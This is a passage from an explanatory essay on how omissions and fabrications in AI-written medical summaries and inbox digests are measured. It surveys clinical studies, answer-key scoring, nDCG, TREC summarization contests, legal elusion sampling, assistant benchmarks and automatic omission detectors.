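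How much a summary shortens its source matters at least as much. In Bedi and colleagues' five medical collections, fabrication rates stayed between 4% and 9%, while omission rates rose from about 10% for lightly condensed documents to between 44% and 61% for heavily condensed ones. The summaries in the San Francisco and primary care studies were only three to four times shorter than their sources. A digest that turned 100 messages of 80 words each into eight lines of 20 words would be 50 times shorter.

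Instructions also affect how often the same model omits or invents things. Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 not to add anything that was not in the note, but did not warn it against leaving things out. Asgari and colleagues revised their instructions repeatedly. In one series of experiments, more detailed rules on style and content cut major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to zero. That zero is probably optimistic, because the researchers were comparing prompts on a small set of transcripts and improving them as they went. When they had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major fabrications from 4 to 25, compared with an earlier set of instructions.

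All of these counts are probably too low, since people miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-written text, and that reviewing doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions. They caught about the same share of the other errors. If that holds elsewhere, the ratio of omissions to inventions may still be roughly right.

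### Newer models

The three main counts all used 2023 versions of GPT-4. Williams and colleagues also tested its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and found fabrications in 64% of summaries and omissions in 50%. Omissions were more common than fabrications with GPT-4 mainly because the share of summaries containing a fabrication fell by 22 percentage points, while the share containing an omission fell by only 3.

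A later hospital trial appears to continue the trend. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors received AI drafts by email every morning. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the system used Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked its drafts against the notes and added citations to reduce fabrications.

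The ratio of 25 drafts with omissions to 2 with fabrications depends on counting inaccuracies separately. If inaccuracies count as fabrications, the ratio is 25 to somewhere between 20 and 22. The omissions were fairly mild. Some concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, and others were details that the draft mentioned but underemphasized, which is closer to misordering. The only draft that a doctor rated as likely to cause moderate harm reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment was complete and that the tablets were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk.

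Other recent comparisons mostly agree. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025 without knowing which ones a person had written. The AI versions scored lower on completeness (4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians' versions) and about the same on correctness. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, on tools that write up consultations, also found more omissions than fabrications or factual errors.

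The evidence on the most recent models concerns medical advice rather than summaries. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general models and four specialized medical tools on 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of the answers could have caused severe harm if someone had followed them. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

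An omission in that study is a test or treatment that the model failed to suggest, rather than a fact in front of it that it failed to pass on, so the omission rate partly measures medical knowledge. The grading software was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested advice on emergency stroke treatment, found a much smaller gap between the two errors, with average rates of 38.5% for omissions and 33.6% for fabrications when models worked alone.

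### Counts that go the other way

Some studies found more fabrications than omissions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a general hospital in Japan, reports 19 fabrications and one omission. Ten of the fabrications were serious enough to affect diagnosis or care.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human accounts of 100 hospital stays. After trainee doctors spent three minutes editing each account, senior doctors rated the AI versions as more complete than the human ones, but with more fabrications. This shows that a person's account isn't always the fuller one, but not that the AI accounts had more fabrications than omissions. Moramarco and colleagues, cited by Asgari and colleagues, found that clinical notes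 written by humans also leave things out, with an average of four omissions and one error.

The two errors can also trade off, because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested three older models on intensive care records. GPT-4 produced four fabrications, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none but wrote less comprehensive summaries. Judging the three by fabrications alone would have favored the models that left out more. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since some of the changes Asgari and colleagues made reduced both errors and others increased both.

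### From hospital notes to inboxes

None of these studies examined digests of email, meetings or work chat, so their figures may not apply to them. A digest is shorter relative to its sources, which should increase omissions and limit fabrications. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, an eight-sentence digest would contain a fabrication on about one morning in nine. If six important messages arrive each night and the digest includes 95% of important messages, it would miss at least one on about one morning in four. An inbox is easier to summarize than a hospital chart in one respect, because much of it is obviously junk, but a digest would have to select messages very well before omissions stopped being more common than fabrications.

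Medicine is the only field in which Reiter knows of published claims that omissions are a bigger problem than inventions. He also mentions a company that thinks this is true of its legal work, where one of his students is now measuring omissions. Such claims are rare partly because few people have studied omissions. Reiter searched the papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, another large conference in the field, the count that year was 64 to 1. In an archive of the field's papers up to early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one.

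A keyword search will miss papers that call the same problem "coverage" or "completeness", but the imbalance is too large for vocabulary to explain all of it. Reiter's explanation is that omissions are harder to detect, because a researcher must first know what the summary should have contained, and that many researchers prefer problems they already know how to measure.

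## Scoring a digest against an answer key

An answer key deals with the difficulty Reiter describes because it is written before anyone looks at the digest. It lists the important items in a fixed set of messages, and a grader checks which items the digest covers. The scoring is simple arithmetic, but it is hard to make a key that other people have reason to trust.

### Building the key

A key based on one person's summary penalizes a digest whenever it differs from that summary. The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses summaries by several people instead. *The Pyramid Method*, a longer account by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the observation that two summaries can convey different content and be equally good.

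In the pyramid method, several people independently summarize the same material. Annotators then break the summaries into content units, which are single pieces of information regardless of wording, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. Usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, so the units form a pyramid when stacked by weight. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

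Suppose four assistants each write a brief from the example inbox. All four mention the contract deadline and the fraud alert, three mention the school pickup, two the colleague's question, two the gate change and one the friend's message. Nobody mentions a newsletter. The example digest covers units worth 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 points. An eight-item digest could have held all six units, worth 16 points, so the score is 9/16, or 0.56.

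These weights measure how many assistants noticed an item, not how much harm missing it would do. If all four assistants had noticed the gate change, it would weigh as much as the contract deadline, although missing the deadline does ten times the damage. If all four overlooked the school's message, it would not be in the key.

Evaluations of search and question answering use a coarser scale. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of contests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its 2003 question-answering contest, assessors listed the facts a good answer might contain and labeled each one "vital" or "okay". Omitting a fact lowered the score only if the fact was vital. More recent evaluations of AI systems that retrieve documents before answering use the same two labels.

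An optional category avoids a lot of argument over whether items like the friend's message and the gate change really matter. If those two are optional, the example digest covers two of four vital items. But all vital items count equally, so missing the contract deadline lowers the score no more than missing the colleague's question.

For a personal inbox, the person making the key should start with every message that was in the connected accounts when the digest ran, including any the software failed to retrieve. They should read the messages before the digest, because after reading a plausible digest they may find it hard to imagine a different one. Each entry should give the fact that makes the item matter ("sign by 5 p.m. today", not "email from the lawyers") and a rough estimate of the harm from learning it too late. Messages that report the same thing become one entry.

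### Four scores for the example digest

| Score | Formula | Example digest |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Important items shown ÷ important items in the key | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Precision | Important items shown ÷ all items shown | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Cost-weighted recall | Cost of the important items shown ÷ cost of all items in the key | 115/265 = 0.43 |
| nDCG | Position-weighted cost of the items shown ÷ the same total for the best possible digest | 0.25 |

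Recall measures omission most directly, and precision measures how much of the digest is clutter. A digest that always fills eight lines can't reach a precision above 6/8, or 0.75, on this inbox, so a score of 0.50 is better than it looks.

Plain recall can rank the worse of two digests higher. A digest that omits only the contract deadline has a recall of 5/6, or 0.83. One that shows only the deadline, the fraud alert and the school pickup has a recall of 0.50, but nearly any reader would be better off with it. Cost-weighted recall ranks them correctly, with 0.62 for the first and 0.87 for the second. However, someone has to estimate the weights, and a single large one can dominate the result.

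None of these three scores changes if the digest's lines are shuffled. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does change, because it gives less credit to items lower down:

DCG = Σ gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the digest ÷ DCG of the best possible digest

Here i is the line number and the gain is the value of the item on that line, which in this example is its cost if missed. The first line counts in full, the second at 63%, the third at 50% and the eighth at 32%. The example digest has a DCG of 20/1.58 + 5/2.32 + 80/2.81 + 10/3, or about 46.6. The best digest would list all six important items from most to least costly to miss, for a DCG of about 190. Dividing 46.6 by 190 gives about 0.25.

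The formula also separates the two kinds of salience error, omission and misordering. The digest's nDCG is 0.25, which is 0.75 short of a perfect score. If the digest kept the same four important items but put them first, in the best order, its nDCG would be 0.53. Misordering therefore accounts for 0.28 of the shortfall, and the two omissions account for the other 0.47. Reordering alone could double the score, with most of the gain coming from moving the fraud alert from line 6 to line 1.

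The logarithm is a convention, and real readers may behave differently. Someone who reads all eight lines loses little if the order is bad, while someone who stops after line 4 sees items worth only 25 of the 265 units. A company that knows what share of its users reach each line could use those shares instead of the logarithm.

The score also depends on the gains. If the deadline, the fraud alert and the school pickup are worth 1 and the other three items are worth 0.5, the same digest scores 0.39 instead of 0.25, so an nDCG score means little without the gains used to compute it.

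One morning is also far too little evidence to estimate the software's recall. Catching 4 of 6 important items gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 90%. Estimating a recall of two-thirds to within five percentage points takes about 340 important items, or 57 mornings like this one, and more if misses tend to cluster. Labeling every message from those mornings would take about 16 hours at ten seconds a message.

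### A public contest for digests

From 2016 to 2018, TREC ran a contest that scored daily digests in much this way. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) describes its first year. For ten days in August, the teams' software monitored a live sample of about 1% of public tweets for news on topics set out in written "interest profiles". One profile covered reactions to the Hiroshima bomb.

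Teams could enter two kinds of system. One sent push alerts to phones as soon as it found something, up to ten a day for each profile. The other produced a daily email digest, which for the contest was a ranked list of up to 100 tweets. NIST's assessors labeled tweets for 56 profiles as not relevant, relevant or highly relevant, with gains of 0, 0.5 and 1. They also grouped tweets that said the same thing, and a system earned credit only for the first tweet it reported from each group. Each digest's score was its nDCG over the first ten tweets.

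Digests did not beat alerts on quality, though the organizers had expected them to because the software could look at the whole day's tweets before choosing. Waiting until the evening evidently doesn't help much if the software can't identify which items matter.

The assessors couldn't read every tweet, so they judged a pool of those that at least one system had submitted, averaging about 1,200 per profile. Pooling is standard in search evaluation, but it has a serious weakness for measuring omissions because a tweet that every system missed never entered the key, and no system lost points for it. The scores therefore show what each system missed compared with the others, and they will be too high for all of them if they all missed the same tweets. Anyone who builds an inbox key by merging the digests of several AI models will have the same problem.

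The organizers also paid people to judge the push alerts on their phones as they went about their day. Lin, Mohammed and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the TREC 2017 Real-Time Summarization Track*, conclude that there is no good way to get a recall score from such judgments, because the organizers can't control when or how often people give them. These judges also saw only what a system had sent. A digest product that relies on users' ratings has the same limitation.

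Precision is a poor substitute for recall. *Overview of the TREC 2018 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Sequiera, Tan and Lin, 2018) lists 14 alert systems. The one with the highest precision, 0.91, sent eight tweets in 12 days. The one with the second-highest precision, 0.56, sent 1,836. A user who wanted to stay informed would probably have learned more from the second.

### Days when nothing should be sent

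On some days a profile had no relevant tweets at all. The organizers call these silent days, and nDCG has no value on them, because even the best possible digest has a DCG of zero. They tried three rules:

| Rule for a silent day | Nothing sent | One tweet sent | Ten tweets sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the first rule, sending a tweet never lowers a system's score. By 2017 the organizers had dropped it, citing research that found such scores mostly reflected how many tweets a system sent. The second rule rewards silence but penalizes one needless tweet as harshly as ten, so in 2017 the organizers added the third, which penalizes a single needless tweet less.

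The choice of rule changes the result. A digest that is always empty earns 1 on silent days and 0 on all others, so its average score equals the share of silent days, which was 0.23 in 2016 and 0.76 in 2018. Under the all-or-nothing rule, only two of the 11 digest systems entered in 2018 beat the empty digest, by 0.7561 to 0.7557. Under the proportional rule, nine of them beat it. The best of these scored 0.84, although it scored below the empty digest under the all-or-nothing rule. To reach 0.84, it must have averaged at least 0.37 on the days with something to report, since the silent days could contribute no more than 0.76 to its average.

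The score should reward a digest for showing nothing on quiet days, because readers soon stop opening one that invents news. But with a single average, a digest that omits every important item can still score 0.76. It is better to report two numbers, recall on days when something mattered and the number of lines shown on days when nothing did.

The contest was also easier in one way than summarizing an inbox, because the software was given a profile of what each user wanted to know. Inboxes also contain news that people wouldn't think to list in a profile, such as a change to school pickup.

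### Sampling the unseen pile

Labeling every message takes a lot of work. Checking a random sample of what the digest left out takes less work, and lawyers have done this kind of check for years. In American litigation, each side has to hand over the documents the other side properly requested, often from collections too large to read in full. After software and reviewers have picked out these "responsive" documents, the lawyers check a random sample of the rest, which they call the null set.

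This check is an elusion test. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a ruling in a patent case over neck-worn cooling fans, the null set, or discard pile, includes both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and rejected. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, a professional association for legal document review, explains that the share of responsive documents in the sample approximates the share in the whole discard pile.

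In the cooling fan case, one company checked 2,397 documents from its null set and found two that it should have handed over, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Even at that low rate, 0.08%, a null set of half a million documents would contain about 400 missed ones, and a sample of that size couldn't rule out 1,300.

For a digest, the null set is the unseen pile. Multiplying the rate in the sample by the size of the pile gives an estimate of the number of important messages missed, and recall follows:

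estimated recall = important items shown ÷ (important items shown + rate in the sample × size of the unseen pile)

In the example inbox, 2 of the 92 unseen messages matter. A random sample of 20 misses both with probability (72 × 71) / (92 × 91), or 61%, and the estimated recall is then 100%. If the sample contains one of them, which happens 34% of the time, the estimate is 4 / (4 + 4.6), or 47%. No sample of 20 gives the true figure of 67%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two messages, a checker would have to read 72 of the 92, so it makes sense to read them all.

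Pooling samples from many days helps, but slowly. If a random sample of n messages contains no important ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 therefore still allows a rate of about 1%, or nearly one missed item a day if the digest leaves out 92 messages a day. To show that a digest misses less than one important item a week, a checker would have to find none in about 1,900 omitted messages, which is three weeks' worth.

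ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cautions that an elusion sample by itself can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. A digest needs both samples too. If a grader counts all eight lines as important because the software chose them, the example digest's measured recall rises from 0.67 to 8/10, or 0.80. To avoid this, the grader should judge shown and unseen messages mixed together, without knowing which are which.

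A checker can learn much more from the same effort by sampling unevenly. Suppose 70 of the 92 unseen messages obviously look like receipts and newsletters. Reading all of the other 22 and a random ten of the 70 takes 32 readings instead of 92. If the contract deadline and the school pickup are among the 22, the checker will see them. The random ten help check whether the 70 really are receipts and newsletters. Each of the ten must count seven times in the estimate because it represents seven messages.

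A count of missed messages is a poor measure of harm when one message can matter more than all the others combined. The developer of a product with many users can average results over thousands of inboxes, if those users agree to have their messages reviewed. One person checking their own digest may catch a system that fails often, but probably not one that misses something very important once a month.

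### Simulated inboxes

The author of a simulated inbox decides which messages matter before writing them, so the answer key is complete from the start. Researchers can run hundreds of these inboxes without reading anyone's mail. But the key reflects the author's idea of importance, and an important message planted among filler may be easier to spot than one in a real inbox. Three benchmarks from 2026 simulate parts of a personal assistant's work, but none scores a digest.

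*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents carry out requests. Eight model configurations were given 206 tasks in an invented mailbox of 65 messages, with a linked calendar, contacts and to-do lists. The themes came from the published emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its individual operations ran without an error. An agent can search, move and send messages without errors and still choose the wrong ones or stop halfway.

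In some of the tasks, the agent sorts the inbox by rules the user supplies. In one, it has to move messages from three automated senders to one folder, then messages marked as high importance to a second, then the remaining unread ones to a third. The importance labels are already there, so the agent doesn't need to judge what matters. Claude passed all six automatic checks on this task but ran out of steps before finishing, and failed.

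The 33.5% is a rough figure. Singh and colleagues identified 54 tasks that either required tools the agents lacked or named a user other than the one whose mailbox they had. Claude passed 48% of those and only 28% of the rest, though one would expect it to do worse on the 54. Those tasks were more often graded only by an AI, so lenient grading may partly explain the difference.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the decision behind a digest, because the user doesn't ask for anything. It simulates a phone with apps for email, messages, shopping and so on, and one AI model plays the phone's owner. A second model, the assistant, monitors what the owner does and what arrives on the phone. At each turn it can wait or propose help, such as adding soap to a shopping list after a roommate texts that there is none left. If the owner accepts,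 the assistant carries out the plan.

Across 143 scenarios, the best assistants, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 42% of the time. They were also inconsistent. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts on 61% of scenarios, but all four times on only 18%. It made a proposal on 13% of turns, and the simulated owner accepted 78% of its proposals. GPT-5 made proposals on 28% of turns, and the owner accepted 70% of them. When the researchers added up to six irrelevant notifications a minute, Claude's success rate held steady, but those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 fell noticeably.

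These figures include something like a false-alarm rate, and the irrelevant notifications resemble the newsletters in an inbox. But they don't include a separate score for noticing needs. An assistant fails a scenario if it overlooks the need, if the owner rejects a good proposal, or if it does the work badly afterwards, and only the first of these is an omission. For example, the owner accepted most proposals from Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, but the model succeeded in only 18.5% of scenarios, which the researchers attribute mainly to poor execution.

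The results also depend on which model plays the owner. In a follow-up on 50 scenarios, replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the owner cut the Claude assistant's success rate from 45.5% to 26%. Nathani and colleagues report that the ranking of assistants stayed the same, but the ranking by success rate changed. Gemini 3 Flash came third of four when GPT-5-mini played the owner and first when Qwen did. If judgments about what help is welcome vary this much between simulated users, an answer key based on only one of them is unreliable.

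A digest also has to reflect the information the software has about its reader. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can remember a user's circumstances and preferences, along with the procedures for getting things done, over 25 sessions of simulated life and work for each of 20 users. Later requests leave out details the user gave earlier, so the assistant has to recall, for example, that someone's meal preferences have changed.

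The assistant completed 20.6% of sessions with the memory system built into Anthropic's Claude Code and 40.8% with a memory manager that the researchers trained for the purpose. When given the correct memories directly, it completed 84% of the sessions that involved operating apps, so most of the failures came from memory rather than from carrying out the task.

In the benchmark, recall and precision refer to remembered facts. Claude Code's memory had a recall of 35% on questions about what the user had said, meaning it produced about a third of the facts needed to answer them. This matters indirectly for digests, because software that hasn't retained the fact that its user has a child at a particular school will have trouble identifying a change to the pickup point as important. But good memory doesn't guarantee good selection, and none of the benchmark's sessions includes a pile of messages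 to choose from.

| Benchmark | What the assistant has to do | Best success rate | How far it tests the choice of what to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmailBench | Carry out a stated request | 33.5% | Hardly at all, since the user gives the rules |
| Proactive Agent Research Environment | Decide when to offer help, then provide it | 42.1% | Partly, but it mixes noticing with persuading and doing |
| Memorizing Who, Knowing How | Remember the user and how to do things | 40.8% | Indirectly, through knowledge of the reader |

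The success rates measure different things, so they don't show which job is hardest. Most of the models tested were also well behind the best available by late 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

A direct test would give a model a full inbox with planted items, each with a known level of harm if missed, without telling it which senders or subjects matter. It would score the digest on how many of those items it includes, weighted by harm, and on how it orders them. The Inbox Triage experiment, discussed later in connection with favoritism, is closer to this than any of the three. The test should include mornings when nothing in the inbox matters, and important messages that look routine, such as a deadline in the last line of a long thread from an unfamiliar lawyer. Without those, a model could score well by picking out whatever sounds urgent.

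## Detecting omissions without an answer key

Everyday digests don't come with an answer key, so an automatic check for omissions has only the messages and the digest to work with. An omitted deadline leaves nothing in the digest to check, so the checker has to identify which facts in the messages matter and then look for each one in the digest.

Language models have also been bad at noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models both a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two best models in the test, reached an average F1 of only 69.6%. When the researchers instead added lines about Harry Potter to the poems, all three models they tried found nearly all the added lines.

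Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the attention mechanism, which lets a model look up relevant words elsewhere in its input. A gap contains no word to look up. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Newer models probably do better. The markers can't help anyone check a digest, because a person who knew where to put them would already know what was missing.

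### Asking a model what is missing

The obvious method is to give a second model the messages and the digest and ask whether anything important is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests this method on notes from medical consultations. The main test used 293 notes that each lacked one fact and 202 that each had one fact added or altered. A judge model scored each flawed note and a clean version of it. The researchers tried eight designs, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and how many times they asked.

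With ties counted as half, the judge rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration. When the error was an omission, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In practice there is no clean version to compare, so the judge has to flag bad notes one at a time:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Clean notes that it flags |
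|---|---|---|
| Ask eight times for a yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Ask eight times for a score on accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts in the conversation, then check the note for them in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Do both in one prompt, with room for the model to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods work better because they replace "Is anything missing?" with specific questions like "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" But the more sensitive method still misses nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. The researchers also chose the thresholds for both methods after seeing results, and the thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial products.

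Both methods fail when a note states a fact twice and loses only one of the statements. This matters for medical notes, where about a third of the facts appear more than once, but less for an eight-line digest, which has little room for repetition.

### Weighting facts by a simulated diagnosis

A list of facts doesn't show which ones matter. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, address this for summaries of what patients tell their doctors. A model extracts the facts from a conversation and marks those that the summary leaves out, in whole or in part. Separately, it drafts a list of up to ten possible diagnoses. It then gives each omitted fact two kinds of weight:

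- **Importance** is 1 if the fact is critical to the diagnoses, 0.5 if it is helpful and 0.1 otherwise.
- **Uniqueness** is 1/n, where n is the number of facts that point to the same underlying mechanism, for or against a diagnosis. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each scores 1/2. A fact that is the only sign of a rare disease scores 1.

The larger weight counts, and the summary's score is the total:

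omission score = Σ max(importance, uniqueness), over all omitted facts

In one example, a doctor sees a 49-year-old patient, Stephanie, about fatigue, dizziness and a low hemoglobin reading. The summary omits the low hemoglobin (1 point) and her slightly reduced heart function (0.5). It also leaves out a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the fact that she has no trouble breathing (0.1 each). The five omissions total 1.8 points. The trip would matter much more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

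Three doctors reviewed 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. These figures probably overstate agreement somewhat, because the doctors saw GPT-4's answers to some of the questions before giving their own.

For an inbox, the reader's plan for the day could take the place of a diagnosis. A model could draft the plan and identify which messages would change it, as a rough version of the action test. Uniqueness also works well for an inbox. Only one message in the example inbox reports the new school pickup, so that message would score 1 even if the model rated school notices as dull.

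The minimum weight of 0.1 works badly for digests, where trivial messages need a weight of zero. At one fact per message, the 90 unimportant messages that the example digest leaves out would add 9 points to its score, while the missing contract deadline and school pickup would add only 2. A digest with all six important messages and two newsletters would still score 9.2, against 11 for the example digest.

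The simulated plan is a bigger problem because an inbox covers only part of a person's life, whereas Stephanie's conversation contains most of what a doctor needs to think about her case. If the inbox doesn't show that the reader has a child, a model can't infer that a pickup change affects the afternoon.

### Three ways to compare statements

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compare three automatic methods. Each takes a question, an answer and some background texts, and sorts the relevant statements in the texts into those that the answer covers and those that it misses:

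comprehensiveness = statements covered ÷ (statements covered + statements missed)

The methods differ in how they sort the statements:

- **Entailment.** A model breaks the texts and the answer into single statements, drops the irrelevant ones and compares the rest in pairs. The answer covers a statement if something in the answer implies it.
- **Questions and answers.** A model writes questions about the texts, answers them once from the texts and once from the answer under review, and compares the results.
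- **End to end.** A model receives everything at once and lists what the answer covers and what it misses.

To test the methods on answers with known gaps, the researchers used pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages and a set of artificial texts. In one pair, one passage says that Microsoft Office 2013 runs on Windows Server 2022 and the other says it doesn't. An answer of "yes" reflects only one passage, so its score should fall between 0 and 1.

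The end-to-end method did best. Using its best model, it produced scores that fit the known gaps 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the question-and-answer method. The entailment method did worse than both with every model. In a blind check of 50 cases, the end-to-end method's output was fully correct in 88%, the question-and-answer method's in 66% and the entailment method's in 48%. But the end-to-end method was more sensitive to the choice of model than the question-and-answer method, with a standard deviation across five models of 0.044 compared with 0.009.

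This task was much easier than judging medical notes, so the better results here don't contradict the poor ones there. The end-to-end prompt already requires a list of statements, and each Wikipedia case had two short passages and one specific question. These results don't show that a model could find the two missing items among 100 messages. On the longer artificial texts, the end-to-end method sometimes failed to match two statements that meant the same thing in different words.

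The scores also depend on how finely a method divides the texts. Dejl and colleagues had five models answer 500 questions from Reddit using three web texts each. The answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.83 with the end-to-end method and 0.71 with the question-and-answer method, probably because the second method lists more facts.

To use any of these methods on an inbox, someone has to supply a question, such as "What needs my attention this morning?" Only the relevance filter then separates important facts from unimportant ones, and every fact that passes it counts equally. Entailment would also take a lot of computation. With R facts in the digest and C in the messages, it requires 2RC + C(C − 1) comparisons. If the digest has eight facts and 100 messages have three each, that is 94,500 comparisons unless the filter removes most of the facts first.

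The question method suits an inbox better because it compares only answers to the same question. The messages contain the answer to "When is the contract due?" (5 p.m. today), but the example digest doesn't, and the reader needs to know about that gap.

### Learning importance from past summaries

OmitEHR, the system from Lin and colleagues, doesn't ask a model to judge importance each time. It learns importance from summaries that doctors have already written. (Bedi and colleagues' CARE also separates importance from coverage, but uses a model to judge both.) OmitEHR's rule for finding possible omissions is:

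O(B̂) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s ∈ S : f_cov(s, B̂) = 0}

S is the set of sentences in a patient's notes, and B̂ is the AI-written summary. f_sal estimates how likely a doctor would be to include a sentence's content. TopK keeps the K sentences with the highest estimates, and Lin and colleagues set K to 100. f_cov is 0 if the summary doesn't reflect a sentence at all. The formula selects sentences that a doctor would probably have used but the AI did not.

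The data covered 5,000 admissions at one medical center and contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor's summary of the stay and labeled whether the summary reflected it. A much smaller model was then trained on 3,500 of the admissions to predict each sentence's label from its wording, position and context.

The researchers measured the ranking with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen sentence that belongs in the summary ranks above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. OmitEHR scored 0.828, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.806 when asked to judge importance directly. But GPT-5-mini had also supplied the labels that OmitEHR learned from. On 300 sentences that clinicians labeled, GPT-5-mini scored higher than OmitEHR, 0.857 to 0.820, although that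 difference could easily be due to chance.

The blinded review is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized 25 admissions. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions from OmitEHR and the ten most likely from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance.

| Result per summary | OmitEHR | Language-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
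| Omissions that both clinicians confirmed | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The two clinicians' agreement on OmitEHR's candidates was limited (kappa = 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, both clinicians confirmed at least one of OmitEHR's candidates in 24 of the 25 admissions, compared with 12 for the other pipeline. The two pipelines did about equally well on their top candidate, so OmitEHR's advantage came from the candidates lower on its list.

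Checking one summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on which model checked coverage. It cost about six times as much when the same model also judged every sentence's importance. Labeling all 5,000 admissions was a one-time expense of $678.

The review measured how many of OmitEHR's candidates were real omissions, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. It probably missed many, because it checks only the top 100 sentences, which on average contained just 52% of the sentences labeled as belonging in the summary. Many of the sentences it skips are only indirectly related to the summary. When the researchers trained and tested the model only on content that the doctor had stated directly, the top 100 contained 78.5% of it.

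An inbox checker could test whether a digest covers each of 100 overnight messages for $0.13 a morning, or about $47 a year. It might cost less, because most emails are shorter than hospital notes. The checker would still need to rank omissions by importance, or it would report 90 missing receipts and newsletters. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much cheaper check that compares numerical representations of the words in the source and the summary. Lin and colleagues point out that this check doesn't model importance, so it would also need a ranking.

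OmitEHR's ranking also depends on an archive of expert-written summaries. Personal briefings have no such archive, and records of which messages users opened or answered are a poor substitute.

A detector trained on even a good archive would learn to repeat its writers' omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* audited 98 clinician-written notes against consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts. Some of these omissions are harmless, because a concise note can reasonably leave things out, but a model trained on such notes can't tell a sensible omission from a habitual mistake.

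The same would happen with an inbox. Suppose a café owner's assistant has always left out the school's messages because the owner's husband handles them. A detector trained on the assistant's briefs would learn to treat school messages as unimportant. If the school changed the pickup time in a week when the husband was away, and the brief left that out, the detector would not flag the omission.

### Changing one fact at a time

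COVERAGE-TRACE, from Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests coverage by changing the source. Suppose a meeting transcript states that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. If the summary repeats the figure, changing it to "nearly two thirds" in the transcript should make the summary a less likely continuation of the transcript. The change should have less effect on a summary that mentions only "a large share".

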